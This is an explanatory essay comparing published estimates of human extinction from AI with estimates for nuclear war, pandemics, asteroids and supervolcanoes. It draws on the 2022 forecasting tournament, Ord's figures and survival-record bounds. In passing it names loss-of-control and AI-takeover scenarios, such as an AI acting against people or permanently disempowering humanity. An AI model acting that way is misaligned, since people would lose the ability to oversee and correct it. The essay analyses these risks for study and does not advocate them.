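# Can the risk of human extinction from AI be small and still far larger than other extinction risks?

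## What the claim says

The extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that AI systems, or people using them, cause the death of every human. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes the two routes researchers mostly have in mind: people could turn a very powerful system into a weapon, for instance to make a pathogen, or they could lose control of a system that then acts against them. Estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to near certainty. One position between these extremes is that AI will probably not cause human extinction but is far more likely to do so than nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid.

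The claim has two parts. The first is that extinction from AI is improbable. This is a statement about absolute risk, the probability of the event itself. The second is that extinction from AI is many times as probable as extinction from other causes. This is a statement about a risk ratio, one risk's probability divided by another's for the same event and the same period. Both can be true. For example, if the probability of extinction were 1 in 300 from AI and 1 in a million from the next most likely cause, the risk from AI would be small but still more than 3,000 times as large as any other.

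Together, though, the statements limit how large the other risks can be. Suppose "improbable" means below 1 in 100. AI can then be a thousand times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone only if nuclear war has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so. Someone who gives nuclear war a 1 in 500 chance must put AI at less than five times that figure to keep it improbable. The case therefore depends in good part on how hard it is for anything else to kill everyone.

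Some critics think the risk is far too large to call small. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at the AI company Anthropic, put it above 10% within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Others rank AI below older dangers. Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, worries more about pandemics and nuclear war in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Still others reject numerical estimates of the risk, as two critics do in the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reposted in autumn 2026).

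Comparing AI with "other causes" requires deciding which disasters belong to which cause. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, include a bioweapon attack and a nuclear explosion among the things people fear from AI, and a forecaster could count either under more than one cause. This choice can reverse the ranking even if the forecaster's beliefs about the world stay the same. For example, a forecaster might give 1 in 1,000 to extinction from AI without any pathogen, 1 in 1,000 to extinction from a plague that an AI system designs, and 1 in 10,000 to extinction from a plague in which AI plays no part. If the AI-designed plague counts as an AI risk, the risk of extinction from AI is 20 times the risk from pandemics. If it counts as a pandemic risk, the risk from AI is slightly lower than the risk from pandemics.

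### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Human extinction is the death of all humans. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, means the word literally in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*: "like the last human drawing the last breath". He thinks this is the most likely outcome. Some surveys use a slightly broader definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, Hadshar reports.

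An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives two AI cases in which people survive: advanced systems permanently disempower humanity, or a totalitarian regime becomes impossible to remove. Billions of people might live under such a regime, some of them comfortably, but it still counts as an existential catastrophe because no later generation can undo it.

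A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity without necessarily ending it. Several surveys set the threshold at 10%, which is 830 million of the 8.3 billion people now alive. A nuclear war that killed two billion and left the rest to rebuild would qualify. Grey and Segerie instead set the threshold at roughly 10% of the world's people *affected*, with recovery still possible. They cite the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. That was less than 6% of the people then alive, so the pandemic would not meet a 10% threshold that counted only deaths.

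Extinction is the narrowest of these events, so it can't be more probable than existential catastrophe or global catastrophe. How much less probable it is depends on the cause. A nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity and still be very unlikely to kill the last few thousand people in Patagonia or New Zealand, while an AI takeover might disempower everyone and kill few. Knowing how causes rank by their risk of one of these events is therefore little help in ranking them by their risk of another.

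Public argument often mixes extinction with other disasters. Scribner quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, as calling AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A nuclear holocaust could leave many survivors, so a reader may agree with LeCun and still believe that AI is the more likely cause of extinction. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Broad and Metz that he worries far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI escaping, but the event in his comparison is the death of "millions". Broad and Metz ask how scientists rate a pandemic that would wipe out most human life, but the figure they give, 1 in 30 over a century from the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, is for existential catastrophe. The popular shorthand p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes extinction or some comparable disaster, is also ambiguous. Scribner notes that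 some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

### How a one-off event can have a probability

The numbers in this debate are subjective probabilities. Each measures how confident someone is that an event will happen, given what that person knows. Anyone can check that a fair die shows a six in about one throw out of six by throwing it many times, but the probability of human extinction can't be checked this way because extinction has never happened and can happen only once. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the 2022 tournament, uses the term in its title.

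Someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1 in 300 considers it as likely as blindly drawing the only red ball from an urn of 300, where the rest are white. If extinction seems more likely to her than that, her probability is higher, and she can find it by replacing white balls with red ones until the two events seem equally likely. The event doesn't need to be repeatable. Bookmakers similarly set odds on a particular horse race, which is run only once.

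A person's probabilities must be consistent. Someone who gives extinction a probability of 1 in 300 must give no extinction 299 in 300. They also can't give extinction by 2050 a higher probability than extinction by 2100, because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2050. Checking for consistency can reveal muddled thinking, but it can't determine the right probability. Two forecasters can both be consistent while one says 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 10,000, because they have different evidence or weigh the same evidence differently.

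Human survival to 2100 would do little to settle the two forecasters' disagreement. The first gave it a probability of 90% and the second 99.99%, so it would favour the second by a factor of only 1.11 (0.9999 divided by 0.9). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related complaint in the Scripps News report. She says that scientific claims must be open to disproof and that predictions of AI extinction are not detailed enough for that.

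An estimate can have a clear meaning without being well founded. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who puts the risk between 10% and 20%, told CNN that people who offer such estimates are making "a wild guess". The critics who reject the numbers write that if they announced an 80% probability of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without asking for the evidence. They argue that an estimate of AI risk deserves no more deference merely for being a number. They accept that forecasting in numbers is generally good practice, but object that no validated model or method supports these figures, while governments might impose costly policies because of them.

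### Percentages, "1 in X" and orders of magnitude

Writers on extinction switch between percentages and the form "1 in X". Dividing 100 by the percentage gives X, so 0.5% is 1 in 200.

| Percentage | 1 in X | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.33% | 1 in 300 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1% is one order of magnitude larger than 0.1% and two larger than 0.01%. A risk of 1 in 300 is about three and a half orders of magnitude larger than a risk of 1 in a million. Such differences are easy to miss when percentages are small, because 0.01% and 0.0001% both look like nothing to most readers, although the first is a hundred times the second.

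A risk of 1 in 300 is more than 3,000 times as large as a risk of 1 in a million, but only about a third of a percentage point higher. A writer can make AI sound terrifying by reporting only the ratio, or trivial by reporting only the difference.

The difference between a percentage and a percentage point also matters when people talk about reducing a risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The expected number is the number of people alive multiplied by the fall in probability. His figure is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, since one-thousandth of 8.3 billion is 8.3 million. If it means cutting a risk of 1 in 300 by one-thousandth of its own size, the expected number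 is about 28,000.

### From a yearly risk to a risk over a century

Estimates also differ in their horizon, the period they cover. Hubinger's figure is for ten years, many surveys ask about 2100, and students of natural hazards often work with a risk per year. A formula connects a yearly risk *r* with the risk *p* over *T* years:

p = 1 − (1 − r)^T

If the risk of extinction in any one year is *r*, the chance of surviving that year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of surviving *T* years in a row is (1 − *r*)^*T*. The risk over the whole period is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 0.995%. Multiplying 0.01% by 100 gives nearly the same answer, 1%, but this approximation is inaccurate for larger risks. At a yearly risk of 1%, multiplication gives a 100% risk over a century, while the formula gives 63%.

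A total risk *p* over *T* years is equivalent to a constant annual risk *r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*). A risk of 1 in 300 between 2026 and 2100 corresponds to about 1 in 22,000 a year.

The formula assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. That suits some natural hazards, whose long-run rates barely change over a few centuries, but few people assume it for AI. The danger they have in mind comes from systems that do not yet exist. According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Scribner cites, today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. A forecaster might put the risk at zero until 2040, at 1 in 3,000 a year for the ten years in which developers first build systems that are capable of this, and at zero again once people have learned to manage them. The total risk by 2100 would also be about 1 in 300, but all of it would fall within those ten years. When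 the yearly risk changes, the total is 1 minus the product of the separate years' survival chances, each calculated with its own *r*.

Assuming a constant annual rate can attribute to forecasters a view they don't hold. Hubinger's estimate of ten per cent over ten years works out at about 1.05% a year, and if that rate held until 2100, the total would reach 54%. His estimate doesn't imply that total, because he may think the risk is concentrated in the coming decade.

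A subtler error is to average uncertain annual rates before compounding them, which overstates the risk over a century. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI poses no danger at all and that it poses a 2% risk every year. Her risk for next year is the average, 1%, and compounding that over a century gives 63%. Her actual risk over the century is 43%, half of the 87% that a steady 2% a year would produce, because the risk stays at zero if AI is harmless. Much of the disagreement over AI involves this kind of uncertainty, with people unsure whether the basic argument for danger is sound.

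The 2022 tournament asked for separate estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100. In the results Hadshar reports, the estimated risk from AI rises between those dates far faster than it would at any constant yearly rate.

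## How estimates for AI compare with those for other risks

Published estimates of extinction risk cover different events and periods, so the ratio between two of them depends heavily on which two are compared. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate of 0.0005% for existential catastrophe from AI by 2120. The Forecasting Research Institute lists Aird's estimate of 1.58% for nuclear war's contribution to existential risk by 2100. On these figures, nuclear war would be about 3,000 times as dangerous as AI. The same lists also include 5% for AI by 2070, from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and 0.005% for nuclear war by 2115, from Pamlin and Armstrong. On those figures, AI would be 1,000 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

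A fair ratio compares estimates of the same outcome over the same period, made by the same forecasters with the same assumptions about what people will do to prevent it. Carlsmith's figure covers about 50 years and Pamlin and Armstrong's covers 100, and both include outcomes other than extinction.

Comparing AI with other risks requires estimates from the same forecasters, because some people give high numbers for everything. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which summarises the 2022 tournament, reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks. Dividing a forecaster's estimate for AI by her own estimate for nuclear war partly cancels out this general pessimism, which wouldn't happen if the first number came from a pessimist about AI and the second from an optimist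 about nuclear war.

Assumptions about countermeasures are easier to overlook. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.) His forecast is for a world in which safety work falls short, whereas estimates for nuclear war usually allow for deterrence, treaties and leaders' wish to stay alive. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction from AI a 5% probability if safety research stalls, but 0.5% once she allows for the research and regulation she expects. If she divided the 5% by an estimate for nuclear war that already allows for countermeasures, her ratio of the two risks would be ten times too high.

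### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closer to meeting these conditions than most sources. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects relevant to extinction. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained their reasons, argued with teammates and revised their numbers.

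Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 soon enough to reward accuracy, so for questions about dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the answers of other superforecasters and experts and scored better the closer those predictions were. The organisers gave separate prizes for good written reasons. Hadshar notes that participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the typical estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. But superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came mainly from predicting one another, and since they are a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts before, their scores may reflect familiarity with one another more than insight into AI.

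The questions about AI and nuclear weapons used the same dates and the same definition of extinction, including the threshold of 5,000 people, and the same 88 superforecasters answered both. The organisers asked for the plain probability of each event, so participants had to allow for the precautions they expected people to take. Some teams did so explicitly, arguing that AI safety research would grow or that governments would regulate AI successfully.

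The questions left some overlap between causes. The nuclear question, quoted in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, covered any extinction from "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons". Several teams thought that AI might kill people by starting a nuclear war. Counting that outcome under both causes adds the same amount to both estimates, which moves their ratio closer to 1.

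These are forecasts of 2022. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October of that year, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The superforecasters' ratios

The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates, the middle answers when all the answers are in order. "Natural causes" covers asteroids, volcanic eruptions and other threats that people do not create.

| Probability of extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
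|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Natural causes | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Ratio of AI to nuclear weapons | 0.1 | 3 | 5 |
| Ratio of AI to natural causes | 0.25 | 21 | 88 |

The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 1 in 260. That is small by most standards, but it is 88 times the risk from natural causes, or nearly two orders of magnitude greater. It is only five times the risk from nuclear weapons, which is less than one order of magnitude. Hadshar describes the gap between AI and nuclear weapons as "roughly an order of magnitude" for both 2050 and 2100, but the median forecasts give ratios of 3 and 5. The superforecasters' estimates therefore support the claim that AI is orders of magnitude more likely to kill everyone than asteroids or volcanoes, but they don't support the same claim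 about nuclear war.

For 2030 the ranking reverses. The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by then, and natural causes four times as likely as AI. Nuclear arsenals already existed in 2022, while most ways AI could cause extinction require systems that nobody had built yet. The estimate for extinction by 2100 is 3,800 times the 2030 estimate for AI, 74 times for nuclear weapons and 11 times for natural causes. The period is about ten times as long, at 78 years instead of 8, so the superforecasters treated the natural risk as almost constant from year to year. They placed more than nine-tenths of the risk from AI after 2050.

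Comparing AI with pandemics is harder because the organisers asked about extinction from pathogens only in a survey after the tournament, without debate. The tournament's funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens might spread dangerous information. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 were 0.01% for engineered pathogens and 0.0018% for natural ones. Dividing the 0.38% for AI by these gives ratios of 38 and 211. But not everyone answered the later survey, and the 78 superforecasters who answered its questions on AI had given a lower median for AI during the tournament, 0.225%. Using that figure lowers both ratios by about two-fifths, to 22.5 and 125.

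The same survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Dividing 1% by the 0.074% estimate for nuclear weapons would give a ratio of about 14, but this would overstate the difference, because only the estimate for AI assumes that AGI arrives by 2070.

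### The experts' ratios

The experts gave much higher numbers, and theirs are harder to turn into ratios because each specialist group forecast its own subject.

| Probability of extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons, according to 13 nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Nuclear weapons, according to 44 experts in other fields | 0.01% | 0.071% | 0.19% |

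Dividing the AI experts' 3% by the nuclear experts' 0.55% gives 5.5, almost the same as the superforecasters' ratio. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the calculation combines the views of two groups, each of which may be especially worried about the danger it studies. The 44 experts in other fields probably included most of the AI experts. If the AI experts shared that group's median for nuclear weapons, their own ratio would be about 16 for 2100 and 2 for 2030. They would then see AI as the greater danger even in the short run, while the superforecasters saw nuclear weapons as the greater danger over that period.

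A risk of 3% is also above the 1 in 100 that the previous section used as an example of an upper limit for "improbable". The AI experts' estimates therefore give stronger support than the superforecasters' to the claim that AI is the largest extinction risk, but weaker support to the claim that the risk is small.

Neither group is clearly the better guide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that, by mid-2025, the two had been about equally accurate on 38 short-run questions. The experts were also an unusual sample. According to comments on the institute's announcement, 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. According to the full tournament report, as quoted in those comments, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.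 Concern about AI is common in that movement.

### What the medians hide

Individual answers varied widely around the medians. The highest estimate among superforecasters for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and some superforecasters answered exactly zero. Most of the AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The superforecasters' answers on nuclear weapons clustered more closely, around 1 in 1,000, although one answered 1 in a trillion.

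With answers this far apart, an average would mostly reflect the most worried people. If one superforecaster out of 88 answered 50% and the rest answered zero, the average would be 0.57%, higher than the actual median of 0.38%. The median avoids this problem, but a ratio of two medians can still misrepresent the people behind it. Consider three forecasters:

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear weapons | Own ratio |
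|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| Carla | 5% | 0.08% | 62.5 |
| Median | 0.4% | 0.08% | 0.5 |

The median estimate is 0.4% for AI and 0.08% for nuclear weapons, a ratio of 5, which matches the superforecasters' result for 2100. Yet two of the three forecasters consider nuclear weapons the greater danger, and the median of the three forecasters' own ratios is only 0.5. None of them holds that AI is 5 times as risky, because the ratio of 5 comes from dividing Ben's estimate for AI by Carla's estimate for nuclear weapons.

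In the real tournament, people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. That makes such a complete mismatch less likely, but a milder one is still possible. To find out how many superforecasters ranked AI first, one has to divide each person's estimate for AI by their estimate for nuclear weapons, and this doesn't work for anyone who answered zero to both.

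Medians for separate causes also don't have to add up to the median for the total risk. The organisers asked separately about extinction from any cause, and the superforecasters' median for 2100 was 1%. Their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, natural causes and engineered pathogens add up to less than half of that. Some of the gap may come from causes that nobody asked about, but a gap could appear even if the list were complete. If three forecasters each give 1% to a different cause and zero to the other two, the median for every cause is zero, while the median for extinction from any cause is 1%. The medians therefore don't show that the superforecasters attributed 38% of all extinction risk to AI.

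### Global catastrophe and the 2008 survey

The superforecasters considered AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, but less likely to cause a global catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. They put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% from nuclear weapons and 2.13% from AI. For 2030, their estimate was 50 times higher for nuclear weapons (0.5%) than for AI (0.01%).

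The superforecasters evidently thought that an AI catastrophe would be much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everybody. For AI, their median estimate for extinction is about one-sixth of their median for catastrophe. For nuclear weapons, it is about one-fiftieth. Many participants doubted that a nuclear war would reach people on remote islands or in much of the Southern Hemisphere. Some similarly thought that AI would have little reason to hunt down isolated tribes, but others replied that advanced AI might invent new ways of killing.

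An earlier survey found the same pattern. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The table gives the median answers for some of the causes.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
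| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Respondents rated AI less likely than nuclear war to kill a million or a billion people, but five times as likely to kill everyone. Their median estimates for a billion deaths from AI and for extinction from AI are the same, as though any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. AI ties for the highest extinction estimate with weapons made using molecular nanotechnology (hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom).

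Respondents in 2008 put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 times the risk from nuclear war, and so did the superforecasters of 2022. But the 2008 respondents' estimates of both risks were about 13 times higher than the superforecasters'. People can agree on how AI compares with nuclear war and still disagree widely about how large the risk from AI is.

The 2008 survey is much weaker evidence than the tournament. It was informal, its respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and they had no incentive to be accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some respondents may have meant them as zeros, and counting them that way would have lowered the medians.

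### Toby Ord's estimates

The best-known set of estimates by a single person comes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Because one author produced all of them, they avoid the problems that arise from combining different people's medians. Ord estimated the probability of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years as follows:

| Cause | Probability | Ratio of AI to this cause |
|---|---|---|
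| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 | – |

Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is about 100 times his estimate for nuclear war and 1,000 times his estimate for natural causes, but only about three times his estimate for engineered pandemics. He therefore supports the claim that AI risk is far larger than other risks much more strongly than the superforecasters do. But he rejects the claim that the risk is small, since few people would call a 1 in 10 chance of losing humanity's future small. He still put the risk from AI at 10% in 2023.

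Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree on the ratio of nuclear to natural risk, which is 10 for Ord and 17 for the superforecasters. They disagree on the ratio of AI to nuclear risk, which is 100 for Ord and 5 for the superforecasters. Hadshar is therefore only partly right that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, though not on their absolute size. They also disagree about whether nuclear war or engineered pathogens pose the greater risk. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, the superforecasters considered extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, while Ord put the nuclear risk at one-thirtieth of the pandemic risk.

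Part of the disagreement may arise because Ord counts some existential catastrophes that people could survive, and AI could cause such catastrophes in more ways than nuclear war could. If half of his AI risk came from catastrophes with survivors and all of his nuclear risk were extinction, counting only extinction would lower his ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk from 100 to 50. Lowering it to the superforecasters' 5 would require 95% of his AI risk to come from catastrophes with survivors.

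### Yann LeCun's opposite ranking

In 2024, by contrast, LeCun estimated the probability of extinction from AI at less than 0.01% and said that an asteroid was more likely to wipe out humanity. Ranking AI below asteroids is a stronger claim than the 0.01% limit. The superforecasters put the risk from all natural causes together at only 0.0043% by 2100, so a 0.009% risk from AI would be within his limit and still be twice as large. If the risk from asteroids is no higher than that 0.0043%, LeCun's ranking implies a risk from AI below 1 in 23,000, at least 88 times lower than the superforecasters' median estimate for AI.

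Yann LeCun compares worrying about superhuman AI today with worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920, in remarks quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. He expects developers to make AI safe by "iterative refinement", as engineers did with cars and aircraft, and says that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. In May 2026 he still called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

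The argument depends on developers being able to make many mistakes and correct each one, so that no single failure needs to be fatal and the analogy with aircraft holds. Some teams in the 2022 tournament assumed instead that people may get only a few attempts at aligning advanced AI, especially if its abilities grow quickly. Two people who agree about the dangers of an uncontrolled AI system can therefore rank AI very differently, one above nuclear war and the other below asteroids, if they disagree about how many chances developers will get.

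### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Many of the prominent recent estimates cover AI alone. Axios reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may include disasters that most people survive. Neither figure comes with an estimate for nuclear war or pandemics, so neither can be used to calculate how much larger the AI risk is. The World Economic Forum's 2025 survey of more than 1,300 experts covered many dangers, and respondents worried most about extreme weather over the next ten years, but the survey had no questions about extinction.

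If the superforecasters of 2022 underestimated AI, the claim could still hold, but only in a narrow range. With the probability of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 kept at 0.074%, AI would be at least ten times as dangerous as nuclear war if its own probability were 0.74% or higher, and it would still be "improbable" if that probability were below 1%.

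## Where the figures for other risks come from

The ratio of AI risk to another extinction risk depends as much on the evidence about the other risk as on the evidence about AI. The probability of extinction from AI can't exceed 100%, so raising the superforecasters' 0.38% to certainty would multiply their ratios by only 263. But an estimate for another risk can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the ratio can grow without limit. If a forecaster lowers her estimate for nuclear war from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, her ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk becomes a million times larger, even though her opinion of AI hasn't changed.

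Most estimates for other risks combine how often a disaster happens with how likely it is to kill everyone. For some natural hazards, scientists have good data on how often they happen but almost none on how likely they are to cause extinction.

### Asteroids and comets

Astronomers estimate impact rates by counting objects in the sky, correcting for the ones their telescopes miss, and calculating how often such objects hit the Earth. For *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), Nugent, Andersen and colleagues generated five million simulated objects from *NEOMOD 2* (2023), a population model built on a decade of sky-survey observations, and followed their orbits for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which is a yearly chance of 4 in a billion per object. Multiplying that by the estimated 22,800 real objects at least 140 metres across gives about one impact every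 11,000 years. With so few hits, the result depends partly on luck. One more hit would have given an impact every 8,000 years, and one fewer would have given an impact every 17,000. Still, the estimates collected in the paper, dating back to 1941, all lie between one impact in 2,000 years and one in 100,000.

An object 140 metres across can devastate a region, but it can't kill everyone. Larger ones are much rarer. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites estimates of one impact every 500,000 years for asteroids at least 1 km across and one every 6 million years for those at least 5 km across. The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs was about 10 km across.

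Researchers disagree about how large an asteroid would have to be to kill every human. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, argues that people could survive in some places even after a 10 km asteroid hit. He takes 100 km as his reference size because an asteroid that large would release enough energy on impact to kill everything on the surface and boil the top 200 metres of the oceans. He uses craters on the Moon and surveys of asteroids to estimate the probability of such an impact over the next billion years at between 3% and about 30%. No known near-Earth asteroid is anywhere near that large, and a new one would usually take millions of years to drift into a dangerous orbit, so he considers comets from the outer solar system the main threat for the next century.

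Salotti estimates that 1.5 giant comets cross the Earth's orbit, that each returns about every 165,000 years, and that each has a 2.4 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth per return. The risk over a century is then 1.5 × (100 / 165,000) × 2.4 in a billion, or about 2.2 in a trillion.

Toby Ord's figure for asteroids and comets is one in a million per century, about 455,000 times Salotti's 2.2 in a trillion. Most of this gap can come from the second factor. Objects at least 5 km wide hit Earth once every 6 million years on average, which is a risk of 1 in 60,000 per century. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of asteroids larger than 1 km, and if the same share of those above 5 km poses no threat, the remaining risk is 1 in 1.2 million. Ord's figure is therefore about right if nearly every such impact would cause human extinction. But even if only 1 in 10,000 would, they would add nearly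 40 times Salotti's figure for comets. His figure is a reasonable estimate for 100 km comets, but it is a good estimate of the total risk from impacts only if we are almost certain that people would survive anything smaller.

### Supervolcanoes

For volcanoes, even the frequency is uncertain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite two estimates for eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material: one every 1.1 million years and one every 17,000 years. The second rate is about 65 times the first.

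The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, when humans were already living in Africa. Some researchers have argued that it nearly wiped them out. But archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population collapse at the time. It is still possible that the eruption caused a short, severe disaster from which humans recovered quickly.

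Much larger volcanic events, called flood basalts, occur about once every 20 to 30 million years, and geologists have linked several of them to mass extinctions. Mani (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, calls the geological record humanity's greatest tool for judging rare natural dangers. The record is better evidence of how often such events happen than of whether humans, with grain stores and greenhouses, would survive one. Ord puts the risk from supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000 per century, by far his largest natural risk. Vasco Grilo, a writer on extinction risk whose much lower figures for nuclear war appear below, thinks this is too high by many orders of magnitude.

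### What human survival shows

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assess the natural risk of extinction from how long humans have survived. This takes in hazards that nobody has thought of, which a sum of the known hazards could leave out. For a small yearly risk *r*, the chance of surviving *t* years, (1 − *r*)^*t*, is almost exactly e^(−*rt*). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, their chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million.

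The same formula gives the yearly risk for any chosen chance of survival *L*:

r = −ln(L) / t

| Length of the record | Yearly risk if the chance of survival was 1 in 10 | Yearly risk if it was 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (a fossil from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

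Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 870,000. Strictly, the formula gives the probability of the survival record if the risk had a certain value, not the probability that the risk has that value. Someone with strong independent reasons to believe the natural risk is high could therefore still believe it to some extent. But if a risk that high gave the survival record only a one in a million chance, that would outweigh most such reasons.

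One objection is that only species that survive can look back on their history. If a species needs a long time to develop science, any species that can date its own fossils will find that it has a long history, however dangerous that history was. In that case the record could not show how large the risk was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply with a model in which a species develops the ability to study its own past by chance. Suppose the risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 a year and a species needed a million years, on average, to develop this ability. Nearly every such species would die out first. The few that succeeded would do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years on average, and would find a short record. Humans have found a long one, which is evidence against a high risk. In this model, survivorship bias raises the bound of 1 in 14,000 to at most about 1 in 12,000, and the bound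 of 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000.

The reply fails if science always takes the same time to develop, say 200,000 years. Every species able to ask the question would then have survived at least that long, however high the risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because human development varied so much. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but spread through Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

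Extinction rates in other species provide a check that is less affected by survivorship bias. One high estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. The typical human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. These figures imply risks well below the looser bounds, though the mammal figure is slightly above the strictest one. Modern humans should be safer than most mammals, since they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. The superforecasters' estimate for natural causes, 0.0043% by 2100, is equivalent to about 1 in 1.8 million a year, or about half the strictest bound.

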